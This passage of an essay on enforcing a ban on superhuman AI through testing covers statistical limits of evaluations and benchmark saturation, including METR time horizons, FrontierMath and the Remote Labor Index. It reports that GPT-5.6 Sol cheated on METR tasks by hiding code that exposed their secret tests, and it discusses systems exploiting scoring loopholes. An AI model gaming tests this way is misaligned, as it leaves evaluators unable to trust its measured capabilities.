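The *design effect*, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, roughly measures this loss, where *m* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between items within a group. Dividing the number of trials by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent trials. With groups of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 299 failures provide about as much information as 88 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modelling the correlation directly for a formal bound.

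Repeated attempts at the same problem may add no evidence about how many problems a system can solve. Suppose a system tries ten problems thirty times each and fails all 300 attempts. If it either always or never solves a given problem, the tester has only ten independent trials. At 95% confidence, the system could still solve up to 26% of such problems. Treating all 300 attempts as independent would wrongly lower that limit to 1%.

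Statistical corrections for clustered data can also fail on small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* tested several kinds of interval on simulated clustered questions, and only those from a Bayesian model that represented the clusters were accurate across sample sizes. Another method, which *evalci* uses, repeatedly draws whole clusters at random from the data and measures how much the result varies. If the data contain no successes, every redraw is also all failures, so the estimated uncertainty is zero.

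A fault shared by every trial weakens the evidence more than a shared template does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a broken tool or a badly worded instruction disables the system for the whole session. Then even a very capable system has at least a 10% chance of failing every trial, whether the tester runs 299 or 299,000. The tester can't reach 95% confidence by adding trials, and has to find the fault or start again with a separate set-up.

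For the same reason, a long effort by an expert who adapts each attempt to the last counts as one trial in Kaur's framework, even if it includes a hundred prompts. That trial can still provide strong evidence. In a hypothetical example, such an effort brings out the behaviour in 90% of models that have it and gives a false alarm in 10% of those that don't. One failed effort then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 clean results from a routine benchmark for a behaviour that appears once in a thousand prompts. To know the 90% figure, however, testers need to try the same approach on models known to have the ability, which is impossible if no existing system has it.

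### Many domains at once

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) ask when results on some tasks can support a claim about a whole family of them. They first consider a system used in *m* environments, each with its own mix of tasks. The tester wants to estimate the system's average performance in every environment to within ε.

If the environments have nothing in common, the number of trials has to grow in proportion to *m*/ε², where *m* is the number of environments and ε is the permitted error. Each environment needs its own trials, because results in one give no information about the others. Halving the permitted error quadruples the number of trials. Looking only for the environment with the most extreme result takes no fewer trials, because the tester doesn't know beforehand which one it is. A regulator who wanted to know only how good a system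 is in its strongest domain would still have to test it in all of them.

If the environments overlap, one trial can count toward several of them. The tester draws tasks from a common pool and, for each environment, gives more weight to results on the kinds of task that are more common there. Wu and colleagues measure the overlap with a quantity *V*, which is small when one pool can represent every environment well. The number of trials needed for *m* environments then grows with (1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ)/ε², where δ is the permitted chance of error. If each of 20 environments uses half of the tasks in a common pool, *V* is at most 1, and the tester needs about a tenth as many trials as with 20 separate tests, leaving constants aside. Even with good overlap, the number of trials still grows with log *m*.

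The domains in a ban on superhuman AI probably overlap much less than that. Physics and engineering share some tasks, but results on mathematics problems probably reveal little about skill at persuasion. A regulator should expect the amount of testing needed to be closer to what it would be with no overlap.

### Why black-box tests cannot rule out every exception

In the second result, Wu and colleagues prove that black-box testing, in which the tester sees only a system's answers, can't in general establish claims about every task in a family, such as "this system can't solve any of these problems".

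The proof compares two systems on a family of *N* tasks, numbered 0 to *N* − 1. The first system fails every task. The second fails every task except a block of *W* consecutive tasks at a random position. (The paper calls the exceptions errors, but the mathematics is the same if they are successes.) A tester who makes *T* queries hits the block with probability at most *TW*/*N*. If *TW* is at most *N*/4, the tester misses the block with probability at least 3/4, and then sees the same answers from both systems. Choosing each query in light of earlier answers doesn't help, because every answer before the first hit is a failure.

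With a trillion tasks and a million queries, the block can contain 250,000 tasks. The second system is a very simple program that only has to check whether the task's number lies between two limits. A tester could reasonably object that no real system has such an odd pattern of ability, but can't dismiss this one as too complicated to exist. The proof covers Boolean circuits, a basic mathematical model of computation. Wu and colleagues expect similar results for neural networks but have not proved them.

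This doesn't undermine claims about averages. If the tester draws a million tasks at random and the system fails them all, the zero-success bound still limits the system to at most about three in a million of the tasks. The hidden block is only one in four million, well within that bound. Random sampling can show that an ability is rare in a family of tasks, whatever the system is like inside, but not that it is absent.

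This matters more for some wordings of the ban than for others. "Matches humans across a broad range of tasks" is close to a claim about averages, which sampling can test well. The Sanders–Casar clause about disempowering humanity is closer to a claim about every task, because one workable plan would be enough to meet it.

Averages also depend on who chooses the tasks. A million failures on the tester's tasks are weak evidence of how the system will perform for users who discover the exceptions and then request only those. More generally, Kaur points out that a clean result on one mix of tasks sets no limit on performance on another mix unless the tester can justify a link between them.

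Such a link sometimes exists. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which report whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings. If a tester knows that a system computes *some* parity function, testing it on ten random strings will detect a wrong one 99.9% of the time. Certifying a general-purpose AI system in this way would require a similar guarantee that a system able to do one forbidden task could also do many others. The unevenness in abilities that Aguirre describes is a reason to doubt that such a guarantee is available.

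## What scores mean when a benchmark is nearly full

To certify a system from its failures, testers need tasks that it still fails. Once a system solves nearly every task in a benchmark, its score no longer shows an upper limit on its capability. Researchers call this *saturation*, and it can happen quickly. According to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, AI models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to be hard to answer by searching the web, within a year of its release in 2023. Two months after the release of another test, Lab-Bench, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% on correcting errors in laboratory instructions, compared with about 79% for human experts with internet access.

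Companies had used both tests to judge biological risk, reasoning that a model that does badly on a biology quiz can't be much help with a bioweapon. That argument doesn't apply to a model with a high score, though the score doesn't show that the model could help.

### Why easy tasks reveal so little

*Item response theory*, a branch of statistics that designers of school exams use, explains what happens near the top of a test. In its simplest form, every task has a difficulty *b*, every test-taker has an ability θ on the same scale, and the probability of solving the task is

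*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*))

If ability equals difficulty, the test-taker has a 50% chance. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7.

A task provides *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about a system's ability, where *p* is the system's chance of solving it. This is highest, at 0.25, when the chance is even, and falls toward zero as success becomes certain. A system whose ability is five units above a task's difficulty solves it 99.3% of the time, so the information falls to 0.0066. A tester needs 38 such tasks to learn as much as from one task at the system's own level.

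The table shows the effect on a test of 20 equally difficult tasks. If we set their difficulty to zero, a system that solves *s* of them has an estimated ability of ln(*s*/(20 − *s*)).

| Tasks solved | Estimated ability | Rise in the estimate from one more solved task | Highest ability still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| 18 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 4.0 |
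| 19 | 2.9 | unlimited | 6.0 |
| 20 | unlimited | – | unlimited |

Solving one more task raises the estimated ability almost four times as much for a system that has solved 18 of the 20 tasks as for one that has solved 10. If the human line is set at 3.0, the ability of an expert who solves about 95% of such tasks, then a system that solves 15 can be certified as below it, because its ability is at most 2.2. A system that solves 18 can't be certified, even though its estimated ability is also below the line, because its true ability could still be 4.0. To certify it, the tester would need about 70 tasks of this difficulty instead of 20, or some harder ones.

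Human scores have the same problem. If the experts solve 19 of the 20 tasks, their ability could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 6.0 (taking each limit at 95% confidence). So a test that experts find easy can't establish where human level is, whatever the AI system scores.

### Wrong answer keys

Some benchmarks have questions with wrong official answers, or tasks whose grading program rejects correct solutions. If 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong answers in the key, a system that knows everything scores 95%. A tester who trusts the key would estimate its ability at 2.9 and conclude, at 95% confidence, that it is no higher than 3.2, even though the score sets no upper limit on its ability. Adding questions with the same error rate would make the tester more confident in this false limit.

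The ceiling also limits the scores of people who take the test, but this only partly corrects the comparison. If the experts and the system both score 95%, the system could be their equal or far better, so it might wrongly get a certificate under a law that bans only systems that beat people. Experts who share a misconception with whoever wrote the answer key will get credit for their mistakes, and could outscore a system that knows more than they do. A system that has memorised a published key can score above the ceiling and so be wrongly denied a certificate.

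Faulty tasks are common enough to matter. When METR (2026) revised its main set of 170 software tasks in January, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of another 40, together nearly a third of the set. It generally did so because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors.

Testers can correct errors in the benchmark by rechecking every question that a strong system fails, which takes little work when there are only 50. They also need to check a random sample of the questions it gets right, because rechecking only the failures would correct the errors that lower its score and keep the ones that raise it.

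### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is probably the best-known measure of what AI agents can do, and its recent history is a detailed example of saturation. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model would complete in half of its attempts. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for two hours.

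The January 2026 version has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest takes a person one second, and the longest takes between 20 and 30 hours. For most tasks, METR paid skilled professionals to do the task while being timed, and took the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For the others, it relied mainly on estimates. Each model attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails.

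METR then fits a curve for each model:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−β(ln *h* − ln *t*))

Here *t* is the human time for the task and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. This is the item response formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty, plus a slope β for how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/β). Because some tasks are variations on each other, METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. To find the margin of error, it repeatedly resamples families, tasks and attempts from the data and refits the curve.

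Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved over 80% of the suite. Its 50% horizon was 12 hours, with a 95% interval from about 5 hours to about 60. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* explains that the interval is wide because it depends largely on tasks that the model solves about half the time, and the suite has few tasks that long. Only 31 tasks take 8 hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just 5 of them. The suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the upper bound of 60 came from the shape of the curve.

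That shape depends partly on tasks unrelated to long work. In a March analysis, METR (2026) altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were better than the real ones, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on trivial tasks make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve extends further to the right. Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the horizon to about 7 hours, mainly because the model had scored highly on a handful of them. Anthropic said it had not trained on them. Correcting for errors in the human times might reduce the horizon by another 25–40%, though METR considers that figure very uncertain.

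Other reasonable choices raise the estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28–47%, and that a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The rate at which horizons double was much more stable, which helps anyone tracking progress, but a regulator needs to know how long the horizon is.

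Human time may also not be a good measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming a straight-line relationship and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

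An experiment with a different set of tasks shows how loosely a nearly full benchmark limits estimates of a model's ability. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the time horizon of OpenAI's model when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. The data gave 150 minutes. Adding ten invented benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming Astra would score zero on them, cut the estimate to 19 minutes. That assumption may well be right, but an estimate that changes eightfold when hypothetical results are added can't certify that a system is below superhuman level.

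### Upper bounds for later models

The gap between METR's estimates and their upper bounds has grown as models have approached the end of the suite:

| Model | 50% horizon, in hours | Upper end of the 95% interval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.6 | 8 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 | 12 | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | about 60 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, counting cheating as failure | 11.3 | 40 | 3.5 |
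| GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving out attempts with cheating | 71 | 11,400 | 161 |

In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. The suite therefore no longer gives a usable upper bound for models beyond that point.

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. For example, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's secret tests. Counting the cheating as success would put the model's time horizon above 270 hours. Leaving out those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper bound rose to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR did not consider any of the figures robust.

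It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, because OpenAI's results on other benchmarks and the long-term trend both suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. That is a sensible way to form a view but a weak basis for a certificate, because a trend only suggests what the next model will probably be like, and enforcing a prohibition requires detecting a model that departs from the trend.

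Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

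A work week is well past the 16 hours at which the old suite became unreliable, so longer tasks have restored some of the ability to measure long horizons. But even a good estimate of a week does not rule out a longer horizon. To rule out a month, for example, testers need a fair number of month-long tasks that the model fails.

Some critics think these horizons already exaggerate what AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with data that OpenAI and Google released on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best models in September, Naam puts the METR-style horizon at 26.7 hours, compared with about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI. Naam derived the METR-style figures from a composite index of other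 benchmarks, so the conversion may account for some of the gap. It is still plausible that the estimates are too long, because METR also found that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

If Naam is right, a regulator who relied on tidy software tasks would refuse certificates to systems that are well below human level at research. A saturated test can't distinguish a system that is only good at tidy tasks from one that can do everything a researcher does, because both get the same high score.

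### A staff survey in place of a test

Anthropic has already had to decide whether a model was below a human threshold when scores on the company's tests were already near the maximum. Anthropic's safety policy called for extra precautions once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher there. Anthropic could previously point to automated tests that earlier models had failed.

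Opus 4.6 passed so many of Anthropic's automated tests for autonomy that most of them "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out" the level of autonomy they test for, according to a passage from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reproduced in *The Memo* (2026). In one test, the model used an experimental set-up to achieve a 427-fold speed-up, exceeding the 300-fold mark that Anthropic associated with about 40 hours of expert work.

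The company turned to a survey of 16 staff members. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 thought it met the threshold, and released the model. (It also decided to publish the kind of risk report that its policy required for models beyond the threshold.)

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) has several criticisms of this evidence:

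- The lowest answer on offer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was zero.
- Five of the 16 at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five, and explained afterwards that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Nobody followed up in the same way with staff whose answers implied low risk.
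- One of the five never directly gave the reassuring answer.
- The survey's title and introduction told staff that it would help to decide whether the model was over the threshold, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see".

The first criticism is the most damaging for certification. Even if all 16 people were honest and well informed, their answers would be compatible with an almost 50% chance that the model could soon do the job, which is far too high for a certificate. METR suggested adding an option for a chance below 1%. It also doubted that staff can judge this accurately, since its own experiments had found that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. Estimates by Anthropic's staff of how much Opus 4.6 raised productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

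METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use is good, but it comes too late for a regulator who has to approve a system before release.

Since then, attention has shifted from whether a model could replace a researcher to how much AI is already speeding up research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main finding was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explains most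 of the increase.

This is more informative than a survey with a lowest option of "<50%", but it measures something else. A company's research could double in speed because its AI matches junior researchers, or because the AI is superb at programming and poor at everything else. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. A government department could demand to see it, but the public would still have to trust the department.

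### Will any current benchmark still work in mid-2027?

In April 2026 a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, thought it likely that by mid-2027 no score on a benchmark from 2026 or earlier could rule out dangerous capabilities in the most advanced AI systems. This prediction assumed that AI would keep improving at the same rate.

The main obstacles to adding longer tasks to a benchmark are cost and time. If METR added 50 tasks of 32 hours each to its suite and had two people do each one, that would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and probably cost more than a million dollars. That covers only measuring how long the tasks take humans, not writing them. The work also takes months, during which models keep improving, so the benchmark may be close to saturation by the time it is ready.

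If task length doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, a suite needs tasks ten times as long to last one more year. A suite of 32-hour tasks would need 320-hour tasks, each of which would occupy a human tester for eight weeks. With the same number of tasks and testers, the human work would rise to 32,000 hours.

The prediction looks strong for tasks of this kind, where success is clear and a program can check it, but weaker for tasks that require judgement. In METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scores on these tests are far from the maximum and could well still be below it in mid-2027.

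Tests of judgement may also fill up, however, as Opus 5.5 has already passed the human baseline on TasteVal. A model that falls short on judgement could still speed up AI research enormously by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, as METR pointed out in its review of the Opus 4.6 case. A model that writes useless evaluations could also still be dangerous at hacking.

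So the researcher's prediction could come true even if several 2026 benchmarks still show models below people. But a lasting weakness at philosophy would be enough for a certificate only if the ban applied solely to systems that reach the human line in every domain. Under a "most domains" ban, the tester would also have to look for weaknesses elsewhere, mostly in fields where benchmarks fill up faster.

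The April post also raises a problem that better benchmarks can't fix. If AI keeps improving, systems will eventually have dangerous capabilities, and an accurate test will then stop giving reassuring results. Under a prohibition, testing would matter most at that point. The regulator would need to know whether a system had exceeded the prohibited capability level or had only become too capable for the test to measure, and a score of 98% on a saturated benchmark is consistent with both.

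## Building tests that go beyond the best humans

When systems score near the maximum on a benchmark, testers usually build a harder one. The most ambitious designs aim for *headroom*, a range of scores above anything the best humans have achieved, so that a system can outscore them without reaching the maximum. Headroom is very useful for measuring how far a system exceeds humans, but less useful for showing that it is below them.

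### Problems nobody has solved

FrontierMath: Open Problems is a separate collection from the FrontierMath test that human teams took in 2025. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians propose problems that have resisted serious attempts, and an editorial board judges how much a solution would matter. To qualify for the lowest tier, "moderately interesting", a problem must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. The collection had 50 problems at the end of July 2026.

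Nobody knows the answers to these problems in advance, so each comes with a program that checks proposed solutions. One problem asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, which is a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half of their columns. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to search, but a computer can quickly check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. The change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* provisionally marks this problem as solved by AI in August, after an Anthropic researcher reported a solution by three people and Claude.

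Epoch AI typically gives each major new model four attempts at every problem, with up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt. It retires a problem once someone solves it, and does not report percentage scores for individual systems.

The checking programs can be faulty. Epoch AI has dropped two problems because their programs would not reliably detect correct solutions. The need for a checkable answer also favours problems that ask for a concrete object, and AI may be unusually good at those. Some of the problems probably have no solution, and a program that checks whether an object has the right properties cannot confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI's rough guess is that 10% to 40% are unsolvable. If that is right, even a system that could solve every solvable problem would fail 5 to 20 out of 50.

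It can also be hard to tell whether a system solved a problem on its own. One of the people who solved a problem about the Mathieu group M23 said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. In September, Epoch AI added the label "human + AI" for solutions that people steered but would probably not have found without AI.

A second collection does not require a concrete object. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) presents 68 important unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and chosen by the mathematician Thomas Bloom. Models must write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. With one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 per attempt, GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and four other models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra brought its total to five, at a cost of over $220,000. It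 solved two of those five in only one of three attempts each.

Requiring proofs in Lean makes them easy to check but harder to produce. An earlier AI solution to one of Erdős's problems took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could therefore find a proof and still fail the test because it couldn't write the proof in Lean.

### When people fail too

Astra's failures on the other 63 Erdős problems don't place it below humans, because no human has solved them either. For any task, there are four possible results:

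| | The system solves it | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Some people solve it** | No sign of a shortfall | Evidence that the system is below those people |
| **Nobody has solved it** | Evidence that the system is above people | No evidence that the system is below people |

In item response theory, a system that fails a task probably has an ability θ not far above the task's difficulty *b*. Testers can estimate *b* when some people solve the task and others don't. If nobody has solved it, they know only that *b* is high, so a failure at best sets an upper bound on the system's ability at some unknown level above the best humans.

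OpenAI provided the largest example on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts by an internal model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model had tried about 4,000 open problems and that the manuscripts cover 372 of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases, and 42% came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

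The manuscripts contain no results for the other 3,600 or so problems. People had not solved any of the problems in the set, so the model still did better on it than every mathematician before it. But a developer could report a 91% failure rate and use it to apply for a certificate that the model is below superhuman level.

Solving an open problem isn't always strong evidence of superhuman ability, because the problem may be open only because few people have tried it. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes a conjecture from 2019 that the two people who posed it had tried several times to prove. Epoch AI later removed it from the collection because it judged the problem not notable enough. But neglect can't explain OpenAI's best results. One of its Lean-checked proofs shows that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with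 real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had tried to prove a result of this kind for more than a century.

### Mathematics that people can do and AI can't

To certify that a system is below human level in mathematics, a tester needs problems that some people solve and the system does not. First Proof, a project run by four mathematicians, looks for such problems. Researchers contribute questions they have answered in their own work but not yet published, so no AI system can have read the answers.

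*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four AI systems on ten such problems in June. The systems had 24 hours and no human help. Two or three experts then reviewed each solution much as they would for a journal, without knowing which system had written it. At least one system solved seven of the ten, allowing for minor corrections. No system made substantial progress on a geometry problem by Larry Guth, which had taken him about two weeks at a third of his working time.

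In October, First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems (First Proof, 2026). GPT-6 Astra answered seven correctly for a total of $36. ProofCouncil, software that calls Astra many times and checks its work, answered nine correctly for $1,888. Setting aside poor citations and writing, each problem was solved by at least one system, whereas in June there was still a problem that a person had solved and every tested system had failed.

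ProofCouncil's score also shows that Astra's three failures are weak evidence about what Astra can do. ProofCouncil uses Astra as its base model, so at least two of those failures were due to how people were using Astra.

AI systems are also nearing the maximum score on other mathematics tests with known answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, the benchmark's hardest problems with known answers, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that ordinary people can finish.

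First Proof's design tends to exaggerate how far people are ahead of AI. The human authors score ten out of ten by definition, because each chose a problem they had already solved, after a few hours to several months of work. A mathematician from another field might not solve any. For the June batch, the organisers also tested candidate problems on several AI models and dropped two after seeing the responses. Removing problems because AI finds them easy makes a system look weaker than it is, which could lead to it being falsely certified as below superhuman level.

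People may still be ahead in parts of mathematics that First Proof does not test. Its October problems all had solutions of at most 12 pages, while some human proofs run to hundreds. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent the concepts needed to answer them. Abouzaid and colleagues write that they have no concrete proposal for testing these abilities. A regulator might suspect that people are better at them, but could not yet use that suspicion to certify that an AI system is below superhuman level.

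### Each problem works only once

Once a solution is public, later models may be trained on it or look it up. A correct answer then shows only that the model can find or remember the solution, so Epoch AI retires solved problems.

One reply is that several models can attempt a new problem at the same time, before anyone publishes the answer. First Proof did this in October, testing all five systems within four days. This is a good way to compare models with each other, and a regulator could copy it by holding examinations on fixed dates.

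First Proof would be less convenient for certification. It ran batches in February, June and October 2026 and plans another for January 2027. A company that finished a system the week after an examination would have to wait months or pay for a new set of problems. The same would apply after every major update to a certified system. Ten problems are also too few to rule out much, even if a system fails them all.

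Epoch AI plans to correct later results on the Erdős problems by counting only the problems that were still unsolved when each model's training data ended. But every new solution leaves fewer problems for comparing models.

### Scores with no maximum

A test can also measure speed, cost or profit instead of counting correct answers. In a speed test, the tester supplies a slow program and scores the system by how many times faster it can make the program run without changing the output. Opus 4.6 reached its 427-fold speed-up on an Anthropic test of this type, and many tests of code for graphics chips work the same way. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes one of these, KernelBench-Mega, as a meaningful sign of how good AI systems are becoming at building themselves. In a profit test, people and AI systems could each run a simulated shop for a year with the same starting money.

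This design suits certification better than open problems do, because it scores people and AI systems on the same scale. If experts typically reach a 300-fold speed-up and a system reaches only 120, the system falls short of them. The same test can show that a later system has passed them if it reaches 400.

Even when a test sets no maximum score, physical limits usually do. Suppose a program takes 1,000 seconds and needs at least two seconds to read its data, so no version can be more than 500 times faster. An expert who makes it 300 times faster cuts the time to 3.3 seconds, and an AI system that makes it 427 times faster cuts it to 2.3. A far more capable system could save at most another 0.3 seconds. Testers often don't know where the limit is, so when scores stop rising they can't tell whether the systems have reached the limit of their ability or the limit of the task.

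The human score also depends on how much effort people put in. Anthropic's 300-fold mark represented about 40 hours of expert work, and the same expert would probably get further in 400 hours. A world record in a task that few people have tried may be easy to beat. Epoch AI therefore tries to include record-breaking problems only if people have worked hard on the current record, and it retires each problem once AI beats the record.

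Open-ended scores also reward exploiting loopholes. If the bank in the shop simulation never requires repayment, the most profitable strategy is to borrow without limit. A system that discovers this will outscore every shopkeeper who doesn't use the loophole, without being better at business.

### Puzzles with adjustable difficulty

A computer can generate endless new puzzles, so nobody can memorise the answers. It can also make them gradually harder, for example by adding digits to a number that the system has to split into its prime factors. The tester raises the difficulty until the system succeeds only half the time, and uses that level as the score. People can take the same test.

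Making a task harder may not make it a harder test of the ability that the tester wants to measure. In the Tower of Hanoi, players move a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Twenty disks take more than a million moves, which no person would have the patience to make, but a few lines of code can list them all. A system that is allowed to run code passes at every level, while one that has to write out each move will run out of output space.

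Factoring tests, by contrast, can be too hard. If a tester multiplies two random 400-digit primes, no publicly known method can recover them from the product on today's computers in a reasonable time. A test at that level leaves plenty of room above the best humans, but every person and every system fails it, so the result can't support a certificate. Only difficulty levels that some people can solve can support one.

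### Very long projects

*MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, combines adjustable difficulty with very long tasks. An AI agent has to rebuild an existing program using its documentation, some example tests, and a copy of the program that it can run but whose code it can't read. The agent's version must give exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which the agent has never seen. The 25 programs range from small utilities to interpreters for programming languages. In principle, the tasks could get as hard as rebuilding the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines of code.

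Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI believes the same work would take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks without AI. At launch, Opus 4.7 led with 56%, and every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*.

Those failures would support a certificate only if people could do better, which nobody has tested. In Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Tom Adamczewski, one of the benchmark's developers, calls the human times guesses. Adamczewski also suspected that models could rebuild programs of around 100,000 lines with a larger token budget. If so, some of the failures reflect how much Epoch AI was willing to spend. Under the strict scoring, the best AI versions of gotree officially failed despite passing 2,000 of 2,001 tests, though a human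 engineer might well have missed the same obscure case.

The test can also overstate a model's ability, because the original programs are open source and the model may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI's checks suggest that memorisation doesn't explain most of the results, but they can't rule out that it helps.

Measuring how people do on such tasks is expensive. The estimate of over $1 million for two human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks comes to more than $300 an hour. At that rate, two human attempts at gotree would cost between $50,000 and $425,000. By the slower estimate, an attempt would also take 17 weeks. By Faisal's figures, the length of task that AI can complete doubles in less time than that, every 3.6 months.

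The AI attempts are cheaper, but their cost adds up if a certificate needs many failures. The longest MirrorCode run took 19 days and cost $2,600. At that price, the 299 failures needed to rule out a 1% success rate would cost about $780,000.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) avoids much of the cost of human labour by buying work that people have already done. Freelancers were paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The final 240 projects, which include architectural designs, animations and data analyses, represent more than 6,000 hours of labour. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's and acceptable to a reasonable client.

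The scale therefore stops at parity with a paid professional. Evaluators note when the AI's work is better, but the automation rate counts "better" and "as good" alike, so a system that far surpassed the freelancers on every project would score 100%, the same as one that only equalled them. Mazeika and colleagues also compare AI agents with each other and calculate a rating that can rise above the human score of 1,000.

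| Date | Best automation rate |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | 41.3% |

The latest score, for Claude Fable 5.2, comes from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the same comparison, GPT-6 Astra scores about 21%. It has nearly reached the top score on the hardest mathematics tests, yet it fails about four-fifths of these projects, all of which a person has completed. This supports Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team and argues in the same discussion as Adamczewski that a benchmark is always possible while there are useful tasks that AI can't do.

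For a certificate, where human level lies on the scale matters more than the lack of headroom, and that level may not be 100%. If a second, equally skilled freelancer redid every project and there were no ties, evaluators would prefer the second version about half the time, giving a score of around 50%. Ties would raise the score. Fable 5.2's 41.3% may therefore be closer to a professional's level than it looks.

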